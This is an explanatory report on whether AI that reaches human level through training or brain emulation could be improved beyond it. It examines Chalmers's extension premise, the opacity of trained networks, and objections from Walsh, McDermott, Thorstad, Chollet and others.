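# Can AI that reaches human level by training or brain emulation be improved beyond it?

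## The question, and how AI systems are made

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) assume that a machine as capable as a person would soon lead to machines more capable than any person. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), examined that assumption and gave an example of how it could fail. Biological reproduction is currently the standard way of making human-level minds, but Chalmers argued that getting better at it would not make the resulting minds more intelligent.

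Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it and the improved method yields more intelligent systems. Reproduction is not obviously extendible, though genetic engineering might one day change that. Similarly, copying a brain into a computer or training a large network on what people have written and done might produce a human-level AI that nobody knows how to improve. The trained network might also stop near the level of the people whose work it learned from.

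### The terms and the argument

*Human-level* AI can do what an average person can do with the mind. Chalmers defines *AI+* as AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and *AI++*, or superintelligence, as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These definitions compare AI with people as they are now, without enhancement by future drugs or brain implants.

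These definitions leave a wide gap between human level and AI+, covering the range of human ability from average to best. A system that outperforms the average person but not the best mathematicians and novelists falls in this gap.

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long (the *equivalence* premise).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the *extension* premise).
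3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the *amplification* premise).

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His third premise derives from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Only the second premise is at issue here. Someone who expects human-level AI but thinks Good's runaway process is a fantasy still needs a view on whether AI will then surpass human level. Chalmers defends the second premise by arguing that human-level AI will come either from an extendible method or from one that soon helps people find an extendible method.

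All three premises hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. So a worldwide ban on AI research that kept AI+ from ever appearing would not refute the extension premise. But if researchers tried hard for decades and found no way to improve a human-level system, that would refute it, because they would have lacked the capacity. Chalmers admits that the distinction is not always clear, and a shortage of resources could count as either a defeater or a lack of capacity.

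### How developers make a model

The AI systems that most people now use come from deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers build a network of simple processing units in many layers, and training sets the strength of the connections between the units. Developers do not write out instructions for each task. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight or parameter, and a *model* is the network with all its numbers filled in. Kimi K3, a model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

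The leading American companies disclose little about how they make their models. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed. An open model is therefore a better example. In November 2026 the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of six models along with their parameters, training data, logs and code. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, and about 23 billion of them are active for any one piece of text.

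**Pretraining** comes first and takes most of the compute, meaning the calculations that go into training or running a system. Developers cut text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words; the larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of about 250,000 of them. The untrained network receives a passage and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the error is about 0.69; if it was one in a hundred, the error is about 4.6; and if the network was completely certain of the right token, the error is zero. An algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would have lowered the error, adjusts all the parameters slightly, and repeats the process with the next passage.

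The largest K2-Horizon model learned in this way from 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. The network acquires grammar and chemistry because they help it predict text, without anyone programming them in. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to how prediction error falls as developers add compute and data.

Some of that text is synthetic, meaning that machines generated it. The K2 Team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic material for pretraining its models. "Trained on human text" is therefore a loose description of a model from late 2026, although the machines that generated the synthetic material learned largely from human text. A shorter second stage continues the same prediction task on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with passages of up to 512,000 tokens.

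**Reinforcement learning** comes next. The model produces its own attempts instead of predicting other people's text. Each attempt is scored, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The score can come from people, such as the crowd workers Anthropic pays to choose between a model's answers, or from an automatic check, such as a test suite for a computer program. Anything that distinguishes good output from bad in this way is called a *verifier*.

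For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team trained five specialised versions in parallel, one each for search, office-style knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when it should. Each version worked in a sandbox, with a search engine or in conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the result. The team then merged the five sets of parameters into one, which took a few minutes, and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning took about 4.7 days and the training on demonstrations took 8.6. Reinforcement learning matters for the extension premise because a verifier rewards an attempt for succeeding, whether or not any person would have approached the task that way.

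**Compute at run time** also affects what a model can do, without changing its parameters. Since OpenAI's o1 model of December 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* credits o1 with showing that longer reasoning raises scores in mathematics and coding. Users can often choose how much reasoning to pay for, so one trained model can perform at different levels. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, treats the model's "effort" as a setting to adjust to the task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from run-time compute and from the training that follows pretraining, and less from size alone.

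### Why the result is opaque

A model made this way is *opaque*. Its abilities come from numbers that training has set, and its makers cannot read those numbers as a design. In an ordinary payroll program, a programmer can find the line that computes the tax and change it. Nobody wrote such a line into the 758 gigabytes of parameters in the largest K2-Horizon model. Researchers can study the inside of a network, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of current models as "poorly understood".

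The K2 Team's models are opaque even though the team has published nearly everything about them. The training recipe is not opaque. The team can state how fast it adjusted the parameters, what data it used and in what proportions, and the order of the training stages. It can change any of these for the next model without being able to interpret the last one.

### Brain emulation

An emulated brain would be opaque too, since its numbers would come from brain tissue. *Brain emulation* is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, also require the model to produce that behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain. They compare an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model could imitate the writer's style and opinions,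 but if a user asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

To make an emulation, researchers would first record the activity of the living brain. After death they would slice and image the tissue to map which neurons connect to which, then build a model of the neurons and connections and fit it to the recordings. Researchers are a long way from doing this for a person. They have complete wiring maps of adult fruit flies, including the male brain that Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes. But Zanichelli and colleagues found no method that could capture the individual firings of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes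 a plan to train a model of the human brain on data collected over five years, and notes doubts about its feasibility. Even this model would not be a copy of one person's brain.

### What "beyond human level" can mean

Chalmers judges intelligence only by behaviour, meaning the outputs a system produces and those it would produce in other circumstances. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that a machine could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside, arguing that apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not anything conscious produced them. This report also judges intelligence by behaviour.

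Behaviour is weaker evidence that a system is a faithful copy of a brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring map of a nematode worm to a simulated fly's body, using reinforcement learning to train a network that links the two. The simulated fly walked like a real one, even though worms have no legs. So lifelike behaviour could show that a future system had reached human level, but not that it emulated a person's brain.

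Chalmers first assumes that a single measure of intelligence ranks all systems, then shows that his argument works without one if it starts from a specific ability such as programming. When abilities are considered separately, "beyond human level" has at least three senses.

A system may be **better than the best person at one task**. This is the easiest sense to test. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July 2026, with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The task was to work out from a small set of measurements how RNA sequences affect an unknown property, then to predict the scores of new sequences and design better ones. Anthropic decided in advance that the model would pass a first mark if its average beat three quarters of the participants, and a second if its average beat the best of them. Opus 5 passed the first mark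 on both prediction and design. One of its eight attempts at prediction also beat the best participant, but the second mark required its average to do so.

A system that was **better than the best person at every task** would count as AI+ on any measure. AI+ does not strictly require this, since one person can be more intelligent than another without being better at everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current models' abilities "jagged", because the same system can excel at difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. Records at many single tasks are therefore evidence for AI+ without being proof of it.

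Or a system may be **equal to people in quality but faster, or more numerous**. Chalmers does not count speed alone as intelligence, so a human-level program that ran a hundred times faster would still be at human level. But a thousand copies of a competent researcher, each working at ten times human speed, would do ten thousand years of one person's work in a year. Developers can already sell speed separately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster, at a higher price.

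For trained models, there is no sharp line between faster and better. More run-time compute often produces a better answer, so a faster model can do better work in the same hour. Any comparison with people therefore has to include the time and resources each side had. In the RNA test, the people were told to spend no more than two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computer time and up to a million tokens.

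## The argument that a method which reaches human level reaches further

Computer products go out of date soon after they appear, because somebody makes a better one. Chalmers expects human-level AI to go the same way, and this precedent is his first reason for believing the extension premise. He then sets the reasoning out in steps:

1. If there is human-level AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
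2. If they produced it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition of "extendible". An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems, so anyone who has one will soon be able to extend it, and doing so will yield more intelligent systems. Chalmers points this out and concludes that only step 1 is in question. The dispute is therefore about which method will reach human level first, and whether it will be extendible.

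Step 3 has a small gap, though, because AI+ has to surpass the best human, not just the average one. A method that people could improve from average human level to somewhat above it, but no further, would count as extendible without ever yielding AI+. The gap closes if "extendible" means that people can easily improve the method past the best human, but then step 1 claims more and is harder to establish.

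Chalmers thinks brain emulation, like reproduction, is not obviously extendible, because a more accurate simulation of a person is still a simulation of that person. He thinks the other candidate methods probably are. Direct programming would be extendible because people can improve almost every program they write, although he doubts anyone will reach human level this way. With machine learning, people could improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. They could improve and extend artificial evolution in the same way, which breeds programs by varying them and keeping the better ones.

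Emulation might still reach human level first. In that case, Chalmers argues, it would help people find an extendible method. Emulated researchers could work on faster hardware or in large groups, and scientists could study emulations to learn how thinking works.

He also notes two ways to resist the argument, neither of which he finds very plausible. Humans might be at a limit of intelligence, or people's ability to create intelligence might run out at exactly their own level. The second would be an odd coincidence, but it might happen because it is hard to understand how copied brains and trained networks work.

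### The objection from opacity

Most products in Chalmers's precedent had designers who could read the design and change it, like the programmer of a payroll program. Suppose a laboratory has a working copy of an average person's brain. Nobody knows why these particular connections produce a mind that can do arithmetic and follow a conversation, and a random change to a working system is more likely to damage it than improve it. More accurate copying would not help either, because even an exact copy would only match the original brain's abilities.

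A trained network is in a similar position if its training amounts to imitation, because imitation cannot improve it once it does what people do. Chalmers's fallback helps little, since the network would be one more average mind in a field where many excellent minds have not worked out how intelligence arises. It would also understand its own workings no better than people understand theirs.

Nobody seems to have published the objection in quite this form. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, came close in a commentary that Chalmers answered in 2012. Aleksander wrote that designing a system more intelligent than humans requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of the mind. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation could reach human level with little theory, and that researchers could then develop the theory by experimenting on the emulation. He added that machine learning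 and artificial evolution might take a quite different route from human intelligence, and so might not need self-knowledge at all. The point about learning and evolution is stronger, because the point about emulation relies on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy remarked in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that people already have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still do not understand how it gives rise to their intelligence, so having the code for a mind is evidently not enough to understand it.

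But the objection holds only if improvement requires understanding, and evolution is a counterexample. It produced human intelligence from much simpler animals without foresight. Cattle breeders raised milk yields long before anyone knew what a gene was. They needed variation among their animals and a way to tell a better cow from a worse one.

Evolution is good evidence that improvement without understanding can happen, but it does not show that the process is quick or easy to repeat. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in their commentary that the evolution of intelligence might be extremely rare. Our own existence does not rule this out, because any beings able to ask the question must come from a place where intelligence did evolve. Chalmers conceded that, because of such doubts, evolution should have a secondary place in his case for human-level AI.

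### What there is to extend

Chalmers's argument is about methods, while opacity is a property of a finished AI. People might extend the AI itself, the method that made it, or a successor method that they find with the AI's help. How the objection applies depends on which of these they extend and on how the AI was made.

The objection is strongest for **an emulated brain**. To extend the system, researchers would have to alter a brain that they do not understand, though they could try changes on copies and discard the failures. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea of an intelligence explosion, has no doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that people could improve emulations at first. The improvements he discusses, which come from Bostrom, are simplifying the simulation so that it runs faster and emulating different people. Neither would produce AI+, since speed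 alone does not count and an emulation of the cleverest person alive would only equal that person.

Extending the method fails for the same reason. Better scanning brings the copy closer to the original and then stops.

That leaves a successor method. If human level means the level of an average person, an emulation at that level might contribute nothing to finding one, because the average person cannot do AI research. Thorstad makes a similar point about the computing pioneer Alan Turing, many of whose contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but were far less able to design intelligent machines. A laboratory could get round this by emulating its best researchers and running thousands of the emulations at high speed. That would greatly increase the research effort and would probably turn up an extendible method if one exists, but it would not show that one does.

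Opacity is less of an obstacle to improving **a network trained only to predict human text**. Nobody can improve it by editing its parameters by hand, but developers can continue its training, or apply the same method to a larger network with more data, and the prediction error will fall.

Because the network learns from what people wrote, a falling error might still mean only that it matches people more closely. But the text includes the work of excellent mathematicians as well as average writers, so there is no obvious reason for the network to stop at the average. It is harder to say whether it could surpass the best of them. If it were good enough at writing code and suggesting experiments, it could also help look for a successor method.

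An extendible method also has to be *easy* to improve. Thorstad notes that the scaling laws are power laws. Under such a law, each equal proportional cut in error multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. If the first cut takes ten times the compute, two cuts take a hundred times and three take a thousand. Developers would know how to improve the method but might be unable to afford the compute.

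**A network trained further by reinforcement learning** is the hardest case for the objection. This training improves an opaque network at whatever the verifier scores without anyone reading the parameters, which is close to what the cattle breeders did. Developers can also extend the method by adding harder tasks, better verifiers and more compute. A proof checker, for instance, accepts a correct proof that no person would have found. Even the search for a successor method can have a verifier, because researchers can test a new learning algorithm by training a small network with it and measuring the error.

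The verifier limits how far this kind of training can go. If the only judge of an essay or a business plan is a person, training can improve the work only as far as that person can tell better from worse. People can often recognise work they could not have produced, so the limit may lie above the judge's own ability. But there is still a limit, so some of the objection holds for tasks like these.

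### Doing a task and improving at it

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh objected directly to Chalmers's sentence about machine learning. He argued that such reasoning confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve at it, and called this one of the strongest arguments against a singularity. A system that learns to understand text or prove identities does not, by doing so, learn to improve its own learning algorithm. Walsh added that progress in learning algorithms had been neither especially rapid nor easy, and that an algorithm often "tops out" on a task, after which more tuning doesn't help.

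He gave two illustrations. Deep learning had recently become much better at recognising speech and images, but this had done nothing to improve deep learning itself, and every advance in the algorithms had taken people hard work. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. Average IQ scores have risen over the past century, but only slowly.

Walsh's objection does not address Chalmers's claim, because Walsh asked whether the system could improve the algorithm, while Chalmers wrote that "we", meaning people, would be able to. The extension premise requires only that people can. Chalmers also wrote of extending the learning process, and Walsh himself reported that deep learning's gains had come largely from larger data sets and deeper networks, which extend the method while leaving the basic algorithm much the same. In 2016 Walsh predicted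 that AI would reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years, perhaps with people programming much of it "painfully", but he doubted that runaway growth would follow.

Yampolskiy answered that a superintelligent system would by definition surpass people in every field, including AI research, and so could improve its successors as far as physical and theoretical limits allow. He still called Walsh's point probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion, because nobody knows whether such improvement is possible. He assumes a system that is already superintelligent, so his answer does not show that AI could get from human level to AI+.

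*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) replies more directly, with the example of a child whose schooling improves her mental algorithms as well as her knowledge. Schooling blurs Walsh's distinction, but it has not taken children beyond the human range.

The distinction also depends on the task. Recognising speech is unrelated to designing algorithms, but some of what AI systems now do is much closer to it. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an internal research version of Anthropic's Claude proved VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about how much arithmetic certain calculations require, and wrote the formal verification. A system that can prove a theorem about the limits of algorithms has a good part of the skill needed to invent a better learning algorithm, though the two tasks are not the same.

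### McDermott's theorem

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, tried to show mathematically in *Theorem (informal statement): There are no “extendible methods” in David Chalmers’s sense* (2012) that Chalmers's argument could not work unless P = NP.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. If a problem involves 100 yes-or-no choices, a method whose number of steps is the cube of the problem's size needs a million steps, while trying every combination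 takes about 10^30.

The hardest problems in NP are called *NP-complete*, and a quick method for any one of them would give a quick method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, which would mean that no such method exists. That question was still open in late November 2026, but Claude's theorem settles an algebraic counterpart of it. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, the theorem concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. It shows that calculating the permanent by addition and multiplication takes more operations than any fixed power of the table's size.

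McDermott gave "extendible" a strict meaning. The method must produce a series of programs, each of which quickly solves every problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, with the size growing from one program to the next. Anyone with a large problem could run the method until it produced a program that could handle that size, and then run the program. If each round of improvement were quick, this would be a quick way to solve an NP-complete problem, and P would equal NP. So if P does not equal NP, there is no such method.

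Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2012 book chapter, agreed that P probably does not equal NP but said this did not matter. They argued that an intelligence explosion requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, not to solve every problem in some NP-complete class quickly. Muehlhauser reported that he sent McDermott this reply and that McDermott agreed with it.

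The extension premise requires even less. One person can be much better than another at drawing up school timetables, a hard problem of this kind, although neither has a quick method that works for every school. If P does not equal NP, that restricts both of them equally but does not remove the difference in skill.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord also substituted a mathematical property for intelligence. He argued that ordinary computers can never create machines of a higher computational class, which could compute things no ordinary computer can, and so can never create superintelligence. Chalmers replied that if human brains belong to the same class as ordinary computers, then so do the brains of mice, apes and Einstein. The class would then include very different degrees of intelligence, and Bringsjord's argument doesn't show that humans are near the top of it.

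### How far the first step must reach

According to Chalmers, McDermott (2012) also objected, in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, that no method is extendible without limit. This objection does not depend on P and NP. Chalmers accepted that it might be right but answered that "small finite extendibility is enough", because the method only has to get from human-level AI to AI+. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to find new methods of their own, so no single method would have to be extendible without limit.

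This reply is sound, but it doesn't settle what counts as small. The method has to cover at least the distance from the average person to the best, and nobody knows in advance how much compute, data or ingenuity that will take. The distance looks small compared with the gap between a mouse and a person, but it can seem large to someone trying to become a great mathematician.

A teacher in the audience at a talk by Chalmers in Berkeley offered a parody that shows the difficulty. In it, a *superteacher* is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teachers also train teachers, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". The parody has the same form as Good's argument about machines, yet hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion.

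Chalmers suggested that the parody goes wrong because no simple extension of ordinary teacher training obviously produces a superteacher. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not have pupils who are 10 percent better, and returns may diminish because of the limited capacity of the pupils' brains. He noted that a defender of the original argument can say that AI design differs from teaching in these respects.

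Training a network differs from teaching a pupil in at least one way, because developers can make the next network larger, while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has. But the parody shows that people can keep improving a method without it being extendible in Chalmers's sense. Teacher training has improved over the years, yet this gives no reason to expect pupils who surpass every human mind. The precedent of computer products is therefore not enough by itself to show that a method is extendible.

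Thorstad's doubts mostly concern what happens later. He compares research with fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, but the semiconductor industry's research productivity fell eighteenfold, and it kept up the pace only by using far more labour and capital. Thorstad thinks falling research productivity will slow any attempt to carry AI many orders of magnitude beyond its present level, but allows that it may not greatly threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

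The step past the best human might be of that modest size. The transistor example even counts in favour of such a step, because progress continued for more than forty years although each advance was harder to find than the last. The example also shows how progress could come to depend on budgets.

Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have retreated towards a similar position. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and find the case for the weak one considerably more convincing. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities significantly in a short time. Both claims go beyond the extension premise, which allows improvement to take decades and does not require AI to improve itself.

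Chalmers's reasoning leaves several questions that only evidence can answer. Could researchers alter an emulated brain to think better, not just faster, than the person it came from? Does a network that learns from human work level off near the ability of the people who produced that work, or does it keep improving with more compute and data? What happens when a model learns from its own output, with and without a verifier? At tasks where machines have already matched people, did progress stop there, and if not, how many more resources did further progress take?

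## Theoretical arguments that intelligence tops out near the human level

Chalmers thought it implausible that humans are already at a limit of intelligence, but several writers have given reasons to believe something similar. A limit far above the most intelligent human would not refute the extension premise.

Some ceiling certainly exists. Fox (2024) notes in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no machine, however intelligent, will break the laws of physics or compute anything that a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could not compute with unlimited time and memory. Both limits also apply to people. Within these limits, a better machine can still reduce the work a problem takes, as quantum computers do for splitting large numbers into prime factors.

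### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any other being can. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that a brain can run any program a computer can, so only speed and memory limit it, and people could increase both by connecting computers to their brains. The astronomer Martin Rees believes some ideas may be beyond us whatever hardware we add, as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that any special brain part needed for such ideas would itself be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could do the same job for someone who lacked it. He concludes that people and human-level machines could in principle understand the same things.

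Even if Deutsch is right, his argument does not rule out AI+. AI+ only has to surpass people without brain implants, and he thinks people would equal the machines only after adding the machines' speed and memory. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) illustrates this with ordinary computers, which can all run the same programs in theory but differ greatly in capability. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that the theoretical equivalence assumes infinite memory and time, which no real thinker has.

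A person could in principle run a language model with pencil and paper, but at one multiplication per second, without sleep, the largest K2-Horizon model would take at least 730 years to produce a single token. It uses about 23 billion parameters for each token, and each of them requires at least one multiplication. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that gaps this large amount to differences in kind. His example is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

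The person with the pencil would also produce the model's answer without understanding it. Being able to run any program is therefore not the same as being able to understand any explanation, which Deutsch's argument requires. The economics blogger Noah Smith suggests on Noahpinion that there may be "cloud laws", regularities that AI can use but that are too diffuse for a person to grasp or pass on. He thinks human language follows such laws, because language models handle it well even though linguists never found simple rules that explained it.

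Deutsch's remarks suggest that brains can have universal hardware and still differ greatly in intelligence. He guesses that a surgeon who could rewire an ape's neurons in enough detail could give it a fully human intellect, even though its brain has much less memory. If the hardware of apes is universal too, then a mind with universal hardware need not be near the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers made the same point in reply to Bringsjord.

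Deutsch attributes differences between healthy people to ideas, culture and interests, which he compares to software. Patel objected that over a fifth of American adults cannot total a bank deposit slip, and that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch answered that unidentified features of the twins' upbringing could explain the similarity. If he is right, the average person could in principle learn to do what the best people can, but would still perform very differently from them today.

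Deutsch also does not deny that a machine could outdo every living physicist. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on a possible test of general intelligence. If a future model solved quantum gravity, which no human has done, and explained why it chose the problem and how it reached the solution, Deutsch would find that convincing evidence.

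### A bound on learning

The AI researcher François Chollet expects a ceiling for a different reason. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. By this definition, a child who plays decent chess after twenty games is more intelligent than a program that needs a million games to reach the same standard.

In March 2026 posts that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compared raising it to making a ball rounder, which eventually brings only marginal gains. He conceded that smart people are not quite at the bound. He thinks people can use tools to get most of the benefits of the faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall that machines will have.

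The first premise, that there is a bound, is true at least in simple cases. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to estimate its probability of landing heads. If the coin is close to fair, dividing the number of heads by the number of tosses typically gives an estimate about 5 percentage points from the true probability. Without other knowledge of the coin, no amount of intelligence will reliably do better with those tosses, and halving the error takes 400 tosses.

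The second premise, that people are close to the bound in general, is much harder to defend. In mathematics, the axioms already contain everything needed to settle most questions that mathematicians ask, without further observation. Yet Smith reports that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to settle for 87 years despite having the necessary information. Chollet could reply that the model succeeded through more computing rather than greater intelligence in his sense. By Chalmers's behavioural standard, though, a system that surpassed the best people in this way would still count as AI+.

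Skill also depends on the amount of experience, so a bound on learning efficiency is not a bound on skill. The 15.1 trillion tokens used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model would take a person more than two thousand lifetimes to read, at twelve hours a day. By Chollet's measure, such a network learns much less efficiently than a child, but it can still outperform adults at many tasks. If its successors learned half as efficiently as people but from a thousand times as much experience, they could become much more skilled than people.

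Chollet's point about tools is only partly right. A notebook gives a person a perfect memory for what is in it, but does not let them consider ten thousand facts at once. Smith similarly objects that people in teams have to compress what each of them knows into explanations the others can follow, while a computer can work on a large pattern whole. Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, accepts the comparison with a ball but argues that human intelligence is round only in the dimensions that evolution tested.

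Chollet's doubts go back to a November 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes its main claims: a brain is one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture; the environment, not the brain, is currently the bottleneck; and most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. If these claims are right, a cleverer brain in the same surroundings would gain little.

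The claim about civilisation is plausible, since nobody could invent calculus, printing and vaccines alone. But a chimpanzee raised in a human family does not learn calculus, so brains matter too. Pretraining also gives a network access to much of what civilisation has stored as text. Any remaining bottleneck would affect both people and machines, and a machine that can run thousands of experiments at once might be less restricted by its environment than any person.

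The essay also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A forum reply, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that most of those problems belong to universes that behave at random, whereas a machine's performance matters only in our universe, which has regularities. If the theorem showed that machines cannot be more intelligent than people, it would also show that people are no more intelligent than worms.

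### Problems that grow faster than ability

A third argument is that many problems get harder too quickly for extra intelligence to help much. Suppose a planner has 30 options at each step, roughly as many as a chess player has moves. Looking one step ahead means considering 30 possibilities, two steps 900, and six steps 729 million. A computer that is 1,000 times more powerful can look only about two steps further, because 30 times 30 is 900. A million times more power gives about four more steps. If much of the world is like this, a mind far superior to ours might achieve only slightly more.

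But the example assumes that the planner examines every option. If better judgement let it discard all but three options at each step, examining 729 million possibilities would take it 18 steps ahead instead of six. To get that far by examining every option, it would need about 5 × 10^17 times more compute. Even if better judgement made each possibility take 1,000 times more compute to consider, the planner would still see 12 steps ahead with the same total compute.

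Judgement also has to be reliable. If the right option is among the three kept 95 percent of the time, the chance of keeping it at all 18 steps is about 40 percent. At 99 percent reliability, it is about 83 percent. A modest improvement in judgement therefore roughly doubles the planner's chance of success, whereas extra compute helped very little. Exponential growth quickly limits brute-force search, but it does not show how much better than people a machine could become at knowing where to look.

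Aaronson gives an example in which noticing a pattern makes search unnecessary. A person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes without two of them sharing. Standard programs for solving logic puzzles, given the same problem as a long formula, try one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. People were better than programs at noticing such patterns when Aaronson was writing, but he saw no proof that an efficient program could not learn to notice them too. He also saw no reason to think that people can solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

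The mathematical results about hardness, including the theorem McDermott used, mostly concern the worst case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with the video game Tetris. Computer scientists translated logic problems into sequences of blocks to prove that certain questions about the best way to play are extremely hard. Those sequences are designed to be difficult, so the proof reveals little about the random sequences players meet. As with school timetables, a machine could still be much better than people at the ordinary cases.

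Better judgement helps less on some tasks. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, and thinking harder about the same measurements cannot make up for their imprecision. For reasons like this, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Noahpinion, expect that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people.

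A ceiling on forecasting is compatible with AI+. Intelligence is also often useful when prediction fails. For example, people who cannot predict next month's storms can still design roofs that withstand them. Kelly argues that progress also depends on experiments, which take time, and that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. The need for experiments would slow superhuman AI's progress, but one physicist can still learn much more than another from the same collider.

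### Formal measures of intelligence

Mathematical definitions of intelligence make it possible to prove that there is a ceiling. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses a measure that he and Shane Legg developed, based on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a maze or anything else that responds to the agent's actions and rewards it. In symbols, the agent's score is

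Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where V is the agent's expected performance in one environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that environment. The sum covers all computable environments. Each extra bit in the program halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

The total always lies between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score. AIXI considers every environment consistent with what it has observed, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry this out, so real machines can approach the maximum but never reach it.

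Even if intelligence has a maximum, it need not be close to the human level. Hutter compares tic-tac-toe, which anyone can learn to play perfectly, with chess, where perfect play exists but finding it by searching to the end of every game would take far more computing power than anyone could build. He sees no good argument that humans are near the top of even the biological scale, let alone the scale for machines, though he admits that he cannot rule it out.

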